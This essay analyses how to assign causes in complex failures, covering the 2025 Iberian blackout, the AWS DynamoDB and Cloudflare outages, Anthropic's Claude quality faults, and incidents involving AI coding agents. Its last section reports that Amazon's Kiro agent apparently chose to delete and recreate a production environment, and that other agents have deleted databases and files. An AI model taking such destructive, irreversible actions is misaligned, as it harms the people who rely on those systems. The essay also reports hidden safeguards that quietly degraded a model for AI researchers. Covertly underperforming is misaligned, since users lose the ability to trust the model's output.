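The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, was the first in Europe to result from excessive voltage. The simulations by Carreras, Dobson and colleagues could not have produced it because they treated voltage as constant.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The panel's 49 members included people from Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, and from the Spanish regulator, but experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The Spanish government's committee, the Comité de análisis 28A, had reported in June 2025.

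Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises when there is too much reactive power and falls when there is too little. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and heavily loaded ones consume it, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. Generators and *shunt reactors* can absorb the surplus. Shunt reactors are large coils, which Spanish operators connected and disconnected by hand.

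The trouble on April 28 began with *oscillations*, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. The first, at 12:03, had a cycle of about 1.6 seconds, and the second, at 12:19, about five seconds. Spanish and French operators responded by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This calmed the oscillations but left less power flowing through more lines, which raised the voltage.

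The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides, reports that about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. The operators had no time to connect the rest.

The times below come from the panel's slides and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report.

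| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
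| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they produced. If the proportion were one to five, a plant producing 500 MW would absorb 100 units of reactive power, but only 50 after cutting its output to 250 MW, however high the voltage was. As their output fell, the plants therefore absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up.

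A plant that trips absorbs no reactive power, so each trip raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then reached their own limits. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 80 seconds.

The automatic defenses made little difference in Spain. When frequency falls because generation is too low, the grid disconnects customers to restore the balance. Doing this would have prevented the blackout in Ohio in 2003. In Spain it worked as designed, but the Comité de análisis 28A thought it might have contributed to the overvoltage, because disconnecting customers takes even more load off the lines.

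The cascade was an emergent interaction, since no single trip would have blacked out the peninsula. But an infrastructure artifact was also central to the blackout, because the fixed-proportion rule helped start the rise in voltage and amplified it.

### How the blame moved

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's factual report, describes wind and solar output that day as typical for spring. The public nonetheless suspected renewable energy at first, and the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on it and about the plan to close the country's nuclear plants (Euronews, 2026). Wind and solar plants could also have helped to hold the voltage down if their controllers had responded to it. The critics were partly right, because Spain relied on gas, nuclear and other conventional plants to control the voltage, and fewer of them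 run when solar power is plentiful.

A related theory was that low *inertia* caused the blackout. Heavy spinning generators slow changes in the grid's frequency, and solar panels have no spinning parts. Red Eléctrica (2025) answered that inertia that day had been above the level ENTSO-E recommends. The Comité de análisis 28A made the stronger argument that the frequency fell only after most of the damage was done. The voltage would have kept disconnecting plants even if the frequency had fallen more slowly. The expert panel then tested this by simulation and found that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by British energy researchers, also rejects both renewables and low inertia as causes.

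Attention then turned to Red Eléctrica's planning. It had scheduled ten gas and nuclear units to control voltage on April 28, two of them in the southwest. One of the two broke down the evening before. Red Eléctrica kept another unit running for part of the night and concluded in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. That left one such unit in the south, where the voltage later rose most. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica called up another unit, which needed an hour and a half to start.

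EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that the number of units scheduled for voltage control was the lowest recorded in 2025. EPRI, a US research institute, also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that so many can leave operators with a poor picture of the grid. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that own power plants, paid for the review and supplied some of its data. The government committee also found fewer units scheduled than in previous weeks and months, so the evidence for a low number does not come from the utilities' data alone.

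Red Eléctrica blamed the power plants. It said its planning had assumed, as usual, that all of them would follow the rules, but one had failed to control voltage as required and another had tripped when it should not have. The government committee found some support for this. The plants with voltage control had all absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected. The one in the south had behaved visibly differently from the others and from how it had behaved during an earlier episode of high voltage. The comparison with the earlier episode suggests that something had changed at the plant, although grid conditions were not identical on the two days.

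Red Eléctrica and the government committee also begin their accounts at different points. Strategic Energy, which compares their reports, notes that the committee traced the instability back to April 22. An earlier start makes planning look more important, since Red Eléctrica would have had days to react. If the instability came suddenly, the plants' behavior in the last few minutes before the blackout matters more.

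The final report shifted much of the attention to the rules. Several large conventional plants had met their reactive power targets less often than the required 75% of the time. But the rule did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and it set no penalty for missing the target. If the regulator checks compliance hour by hour, a plant can miss its target for 15 minutes and still pass, while the decisive rise in voltage took less than two minutes.

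The permitted voltages were also a problem. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while most of Europe sets the limit at 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The operator could therefore keep the voltage within the limit and still reach the level at which some plants were allowed to disconnect.

The panel's simulations indicate that the grid could have avoided the cascade with more capacity to absorb reactive power. This is strong evidence of what was missing, but it doesn't establish who should have supplied it. Another gas plant, better performance by the plants already running, automatic shunt reactors or a different rule for solar farms would all have added to that capacity. As in the trading-venue example, Red Eléctrica and the plants' owners could each be right that the other could have prevented the collapse.

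### Records that were missing or late

Investigators know least about how the cascade started. The three large trips account for about 2,010 MW of the lost generation. Another 525 MW or so, about a fifth of the total, had already disappeared in the minute before the Granada trip. Power Magazine attributes 208 MW of this to small wind and solar plants that cut their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons. The remaining 317 MW appeared as a rise in net demand from local grids, probably in part because rooftop solar systems had switched off.

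Some plant owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, according to a passage of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Without the recordings, the panel could not identify why those owners' units had tripped. pv magazine reports that local grid companies had no production data for generators under 1 MW. Two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, voluntarily supplied combined figures. The figures showed a link between rooftop disconnections and rising voltage but could not show what each system had done.

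The order of events is also uncertain, because many happened within a very short time and the clocks on different records did not always agree. This can hide which trip caused which in a cascade. Gouverneur's slides give 417.9 kV on the transmission side when the Granada transformer tripped and a last reading of 434 kV before the trips near Badajoz. Both are below 435 kV, which seems to support the charge that plants disconnected too early. But the Badajoz figure came from a system that takes readings at intervals, so the voltage could have been higher at the moment of the trip.

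The Granada reading raises a different problem. Many renewable plants connect to the grid through shared lower-voltage substations, and EPRI explains that a rapid change on the 400 kV side can cause an overvoltage on the lower-voltage side. A relay there may therefore have followed its settings while the main grid was within its limits. The fault would then lie in those settings or in the design of the local network.

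Many records arrived late. The government committee could not compel anyone to cooperate. It received answers to most of its 770 requests for information, but they came more slowly towards the end. Co-owners of shared substations sometimes debated whether to cooperate at all, even when they already had the data. Some measurements came from wrongly calibrated instruments and needed correction. Of the 67 organizations that the committee asked for permission to publish their data, only one agreed without conditions, so outsiders cannot check much of the analysis.

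The European panel also had trouble gathering evidence. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that grid operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder. The blackout itself destroyed some evidence. S&P Global reported in June 2025 that measuring equipment had failed when it lost power.

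The official European scale for classifying incidents recorded no overvoltage violation in Spain for the 2025 blackout, even though overvoltage caused it. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) reproduces the part of the final report that lists violations of operating criteria. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. A search of recorded violations would therefore have found the tripped plants but not why they tripped.

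### What the parties still dispute

The utilities have not accepted the shared responsibility that the final report might suggest. In June 2026 the head of their association, Aelec, again blamed Red Eléctrica for the blackout, saying it had run the grid with the lowest level of conventional generation of 2025 and ignored repeated warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

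Recordings of calls between control rooms could help show what people knew, what warnings Red Eléctrica received and how it responded, but not whether another power plant would have prevented the collapse. At a hearing recorded by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), a member of parliament asked the head of Iberdrola España whether he supported publishing all the recordings, including Red Eléctrica's internal calls. There had been complaints that the published excerpts were partial and perhaps out of context.

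The oscillations are also disputed. The government committee linked the first to the operation of a single installation, which it did not name. The panel attributed it to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain. These accounts may well describe the same source. EPRI asks whether the operators chose the right response, and notes that public reports do not explain why Red Eléctrica did not bring hydroelectric plants online. These plants can start quickly and often help to calm oscillations on other grids. Using them might have avoided the need for some of the steps that raised the voltage.

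The panel was not allowed to assign liability, so Spanish authorities had to do it. The regulator, the CNMC, has opened dozens of cases. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases involve alleged very serious breaches, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and one against Iberdrola. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor breaches, with a maximum of €600,000.

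As with Sarao's guilty plea, these cases may establish who broke the rules but not who caused the blackout. A plant could have missed its target without affecting the outcome, while solar farms that followed the fixed-proportion rule exactly helped push the voltage up.

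## Service failures at Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic in 2025

Between August and November 2025, Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic each had a serious failure on systems they ran themselves. Their engineers already held most of the records, whereas the investigators of the Iberian blackout had to ask dozens of companies for data. Amazon's engineers found the source of their outage in 50 minutes. Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours, partly because they suspected an attack. At Anthropic, the first of three faults went uncorrected for a month.

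### How two programs emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB's network address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS). At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia became empty, so programs could not open new connections to it there. Conventional automation caused this failure, whereas a separate Amazon incident that December involved an AI coding agent.

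AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how the company keeps its addresses up to date. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the machines behind each address and how much traffic each machine should receive. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centers so that updates continue if one fails.

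The outage took five steps (the plan numbers are invented):

1. One Enactor checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts applying it to a list of addresses. It has to retry several of them and falls far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes plans 101 to 140.
3. A second Enactor quickly applies plan 140 to the whole list, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and writes plan 100 over plan 140. It made its check at the start and does not repeat it.
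5. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and every address disappears from the record.

Deleting the active plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another one, so people had to repair the system by hand. They identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the records by 2:25.

AWS does not explain why the first Enactor had to retry so often. The delay from those retries triggered the outage, but without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have kept running on an out-of-date list of machines, most of them probably still usable, until the next plan replaced the list.

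### Interaction or bug

AWS calls the cause a "latent race condition" and "an unlikely interaction between two of the DNS Enactors". The Enactors do react to each other a little, since one that finds another updating the same address waits and tries again. This may have caused the delay. But the record became empty because neither program took account of what the other had done. The first did not detect that a newer plan was in force, and the second did not detect that the plan it was deleting was in use. The empty record is therefore an infrastructure artifact, like the overdrawn account that two programs had both read too early.

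Whether the failure is called an agent interaction or a bug makes little difference to the repair. An engineer who sees an interaction would make each Enactor look at what the other has done before it overwrites or deletes anything, while one who sees a bug would move the check to the moment of writing and stop the clean-up from deleting a plan in use. Both would change the same lines of code. AWS would pay for the repair under either label, because it owned both Enactors and the records they updated. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on.

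### Why the outage outlasted the repair

DynamoDB's address was missing for a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. Much of the remaining disruption came from EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. A management system holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes with a check that relies on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases slowly ran out. Virtual servers already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

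When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system began to re-establish all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

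An invented example shows how such a queue can get stuck. Suppose 70,000 machines request a lease at once, and the manager handles 100 requests a second in order of arrival. A request expires after five minutes and the machine sends another, but the manager still spends time on the expired one. In the first five minutes, the manager grants 30,000 leases. The other 40,000 requests expire, and 40,000 new ones line up behind them. The manager spends the next five minutes on 30,000 of the expired requests, by which time the new ones have expired too, so it never grants another lease. With 50,000 machines, it would have granted every lease in less than 14 minutes.

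Emptying the queue solves the problem. The remaining 40,000 machines send fresh requests and all get leases within about eight minutes, although the manager is no faster than before.

This is a metastable failure, which, like a retry storm, outlasts its trigger. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) defines a *stable* system as one that recovers from a temporary overload without help. A *vulnerable* system works normally, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable state, where it stays busy but gets little useful work done.

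Companies choose to run vulnerable systems because they are cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. The cache normally refills from the database's answers, so it may stay empty if those answers arrive too late to use.

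Huang and colleagues also found in experiments that the outcome depends on how vulnerable the system is, how large the trigger is and how long it lasts. The duration probably mattered at AWS, because leases ran out gradually. If engineers had repaired the DNS record within half an hour, the queue would have been shorter and might have cleared without a restart.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what to call the cause of a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues describe the failure as an emergent behavior whose root cause is not a specific bug. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead start from the principle that every failure comes from a fault. They find the fault in how the parts fit together and call such faults "sins of composition". Each part reacts to a disturbance in a way that would restore order if the part were alone, but the reaction disturbs another part. The failure persists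 when the system keeps scheduling the harmful reactions ahead of the helpful ones.

Both descriptions fit the stuck queue. Retrying after a timeout and handling requests in order are each sensible, and the overload emerges from the combination. But its cause is in the infrastructure, in a setting that one company controls, and changing that setting is the easiest repair. If the manager in the example skipped expired requests, it would grant all 70,000 leases in less than 12 minutes.

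None of this is entirely new. Brooker complained that the 2021 paper overstated its novelty, since control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with similar problems. Huang and colleagues attributed at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade to metastable failures, including one in September 2015 that began in DynamoDB. Engineers had to reduce the load directly, as AWS did at 4:14, in more than 55% of the cases they studied across all companies.

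These failures are harder to predict than to describe. In May 2025, five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues) proposed combining mathematical models of queues with simulations to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. AWS has since promised to test how its lease system recovers and to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue.

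### Health checks that removed healthy machines

EC2's recovery created a backlog in the system that gives new virtual servers their network settings, so some servers started without a working connection. The automatic health checks used by AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, then failed on healthy machines. The health check system took these machines out of service, put them back after the next successful check, and often removed them again. The extra work slowed the checks, which led the system to take even more capacity out of service.

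The failed checks were a measurement artifact with real consequences, as the late trade reports may have been in the 2010 crash. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off part of the automatic removal and the connection errors stopped, although network settings did not return to normal until 10:36. This was close to a but-for test, because the underlying delay remained but no longer caused those errors without the automatic response.

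Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticize the usual definition of metastability for covering only overloads. They describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. The AWS health check results swung in a similar way, but it's unclear whether the swings would have continued on their own, because engineers stepped in before the network delays ended.

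### The attack that Cloudflare suspected

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Visitors to many of these sites began seeing error pages at about 11:28 UTC on November 18, 2025. In a report published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) explained why its engineers had first suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a network with requests.

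Cloudflare's engineers had some good reasons to suspect an attack. The whole network kept recovering for a few minutes and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company had also recently seen a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Then Cloudflare's status page went down. This turned out to be a coincidence, but another company hosts the page and it does not depend on Cloudflare's systems, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

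They also spent time on the wrong service. They first investigated high traffic and errors at Workers KV, a storage service, and tried to reduce them by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Workers KV was failing only because the software in front of it was failing.

The actual cause was a change to database permissions at 11:05. Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a request is to be automated. The file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. The query did not specify which of two sets of tables to read. It previously had access to only one, but the new permissions gave it access to both, so the file ended up with duplicate features.

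Cloudflare's traffic software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. It crashed when a longer file arrived. Cloudflare says the file contained more than 200 features, which would explain the crash. That doesn't quite fit its statement that the file doubled in size, because doubling 60 gives only 120.

The recoveries happened because engineers were introducing the new permissions gradually. A query that reached an updated part of the database produced a bad file, and any other query produced a good one. When half of the database had been updated, each new file had roughly an even chance of being bad. Once the update had reached every part, all the files were bad and the errors became constant. The five-minute intervals were a clue that the cause was internal, since an attacker would have had no reason to follow the schedule of an internal file.

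At 13:05 engineers moved Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the traffic software. Errors fell, which suggested that the fault was in the traffic software rather than Workers KV. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot detector's file was the trigger, though Cloudflare doesn't explain why they suspected it. The strongest evidence came at 14:24, when they tried an older copy of the file and service recovered. Changing the file would not have stopped an attack. By 14:30 they had sent the old copy to the whole network.

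Outside measurements were also consistent with an internal fault. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw error messages that indicate a failure inside a server, so a network fault was unlikely. An attack was still possible, because overloaded servers can return similar errors.

The Cloudflare outage was clearly an infrastructure artifact, because the file would have crashed the software whatever visitors did. Repairing it briefly caused a backlog similar to the one at AWS. From 14:40 to 15:30, accumulated logins and retries slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard until engineers added capacity.

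Some customers were still on the older traffic software, which kept running when it received the bad file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked likely bots therefore blocked many people too, and an engineer watching only the error rate would have missed this.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

AI models rarely show an error message when their answers get worse. Users of Anthropic's Claude had complained of declining quality before 2025. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a reply from Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee, who said that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software, so he saw nowhere for drift to occur. Willison (2025) noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

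Anthropic first said that a software update had lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers between August 25 and 28, 2025, in a statement reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). It marked the incident as resolved on August 30, but a different fault peaked in another model, Sonnet 4, the next day. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's full account, was published on September 17 and described three faults.

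| Fault | Effect | Models | Main dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Lost candidates | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, probably Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 12 |

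The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. The change was harmless by itself, but combined with the existing fault it raised the share of misrouted requests about 20-fold, to a peak of 16% on August 31.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate affects many users over time. At 0.8%, someone who starts 45 separate conversations has about a 30% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while another noticed nothing.

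The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment) and choosing among the most likely. Parts of the software used different numerical precision and sometimes ranked different tokens first, so the most likely token could be dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

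The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. This makes replaying a request an unreliable test, because an engineer who reruns a bad request with debugging tools on may get a good answer and wrongly conclude that the user was mistaken.

### Why users suspected a deliberate change

According to The Decoder, users speculated that Anthropic was limiting Claude's performance or had quietly changed the models, which a company short of computing power would have a motive to do. A user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), pointed to the company's silence and to new usage limits that took effect on August 28, while the problems continued. In its first explanation, Anthropic also said that it often changed its systems to make them more efficient, but always intended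 to preserve quality.

McAllister denied the accusation, writing that Anthropic never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The symptoms support this, since a company trying to save money has no reason to put Thai characters into English answers. However, outsiders can't check the internal records, and part of the diagnosis is uncertain because engineers never reproduced the third fault in Sonnet 4. They reversed the change in that model as a precaution.

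The users were partly right about the cause, though not the intent. The second and third faults both involved software meant to make Claude run faster. Anthropic fixed the third by replacing the shortcut with an exact calculation, at a small loss of efficiency.

### Why the diagnosis took so long

The three faults affected different models on different hardware at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Overlapping faults also make it easy to reject a correct explanation. On September 2, Anthropic reversed the change that had corrupted output, but some Sonnet 4 requests were still going to the wrong servers. An engineer looking for a single cause could have concluded from the continuing complaints that the reversal had done nothing. Engineers can also find one real fault and wrongly assume it explains everything. Anthropic expanded its public explanation in stages,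 and its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models only on September 12.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small faults are also hard to detect in a test score. If Claude normally answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points from one run to the next. A fault that made Claude's answers wrong on 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only about 0.6 points. The test would need more than 15,000 questions for that drop to be twice the size of the chance variation.

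A larger test would miss misrouting unless its questions passed through the same routing system as users' requests. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public. Its privacy rules had also slowed the search, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also lacked a good way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic distribution.

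### Similar complaints in 2026

Much the same thing happened again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code did before answering, because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on April 7.
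- On March 26, it introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The second change probably also caused seemingly unrelated complaints from users who reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because the system could not reuse stored work once the reasoning was deleted.

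Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and related code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

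The instruction to keep answers short had also passed weeks of testing. Engineers discovered its effect, a 3% drop on one test, by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests. This method, called ablation, checks whether a problem would still occur without a given line.

Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but the models were not to blame. Customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or related products, were unaffected, so the models and the servers running them could be ruled out early.

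Users outside Anthropic may have found part of the problem first. *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, from rentierdigital.xyz, reports that an AI director at AMD published an analysis of 6,852 sessions on April 2, three weeks before Anthropic published its account. The analysis could have covered only the first two changes, since the third came two weeks later.

The April account repeated that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models, but one of the three causes of the decline, the March 4 change, was a deliberate choice. Anthropic knew from its tests that the new setting gave slightly less intelligent answers, and it told users about the change in the product.

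Two months later, Anthropic did deliberately reduce quality for some users without telling them. It released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less capable for people developing advanced AI models, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologized within days. It also reversed the policy, as Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. The safeguards did not contradict Anthropic's 2025 denial, which concerned demand and server load, but they make a general assurance about quality harder to rely on.

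A user could not tell from one poor answer whether a hidden safeguard or a misrouted request was responsible, but might be able to tell from many. A safeguard aimed at AI development should lower quality only on that subject, whereas misrouting should affect questions about chip design and cooking equally often.

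## Outages and data loss involving AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes code and runs commands to carry out a request made in ordinary language, often with the same access rights as the person who started it. In December 2025, one of these agents contributed to a failure at Amazon that was much smaller than the company's October outage, which conventional automation had caused. Other agents have since deleted databases and files elsewhere. After such incidents, people usually argue about whether the agent made a bad choice or somebody gave it access it should not have had. Each of these cases involves one AI agent and its permissions, so they provide no evidence yet about how AI agents react to one another.

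### What happened to Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two mainland China regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a February 2026 Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran.

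Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said AI was not the cause.

| | The newspaper's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's part | Deleted and recreated the environment | AI involvement was a coincidence |
| Access | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
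| Second person's approval | Not needed | Mandatory since the incident |
| Second incident | An outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool | None at AWS |

Despite their difference in tone, both accounts describe an engineer using Kiro with too much access. Amazon's new rule implies that nobody else had to approve the change, although The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people.

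It is less clear whether Amazon accepts that Kiro deleted anything. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied this. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column reposted on longform.social, says that AWS has confirmed the deletion but quotes no confirmation. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says Kiro tore down and replaced a system using CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from a written description, but gives no source. The best evidence is still the Financial Times's unnamed sources, although Amazon published a post correcting the newspaper and did not correct this part.

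Amazon's answers about the second incident changed over time. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. All three statements can be true, and Amazon did not deny in any of them that an AI tool was involved. Which part of Amazon was affected matters to AWS's reputation, but it doesn't help determine whether an agent caused an outage.

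### What Amazon has not published

AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. This is not unusual, since AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

The most important missing record is the exchange between Kiro and the engineer. Amazon told CRN in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. So either the engineer approved something or somebody had turned these requests off. An AWS spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had", but AWS would not say what Kiro had asked or what the engineer had answered. If the engineer did approve something, the exchange would show whether it was a vague offer to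 clean up the environment or a request to delete it, which would be different mistakes.

Amazon also has not said who misconfigured the role, the set of permissions the engineer was using. If it was somebody else, "user error" is an odd name for the problem. The Stack adds that Amazon has not explained who counts as a "peer" under the new review rule, or whether the rule covers production access for agents. ("Production" means the live system that customers use, as opposed to a copy for development or testing.)

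### Applying the but-for test

If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro's choice to delete the existing environment and the engineer's permissions were both but-for causes of the 13-hour outage. If Kiro had changed the environment instead, the service would probably have kept running, or at least been down for less time. If the engineer's permissions had been as narrow as the engineer believed, the system would presumably have blocked the deletion.

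The effect of the missing second approval is harder to judge because it depends on what the second person would have seen. A reviewer who read "delete the production environment" would almost certainly have objected, while one who read a reassuring summary might have approved the deletion. As with the control-room operators in Ohio, nobody can rerun the incident to see what a better-informed person would have done. People also skip checks when they are free to. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In it, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

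By saying "not AI", Amazon therefore names one necessary cause and leaves out another, as each side's lawyers did in the trading-venue example. Saying that the AI did it leaves out the cause Amazon names. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the dispute neutrally, but a program filled in its main-cause field with "AI". The OECD's machine-written entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the tool's actions "central". Researchers who count causes using these labels will treat a disputed case as settled.

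The permissions are the infrastructure part of the failure, and Amazon fixed them. The Decoder argues that adding safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. This is a fair objection to the word "user", because the company chooses whether one person can change a live system without review. But it is only weak evidence about the AI's role. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that such access should require peer review, "AI or not".

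### Whether any tool could have done it

Amazon's best argument is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is sound as far as permissions go, because a role that allows deletion allows it for an agent, a script or an engineer. But it doesn't show how often others with the same permissions would have chosen to delete the environment.

For a single task, the risk is roughly

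chance of choosing to delete × chance that permissions allow it × chance that nobody stops it

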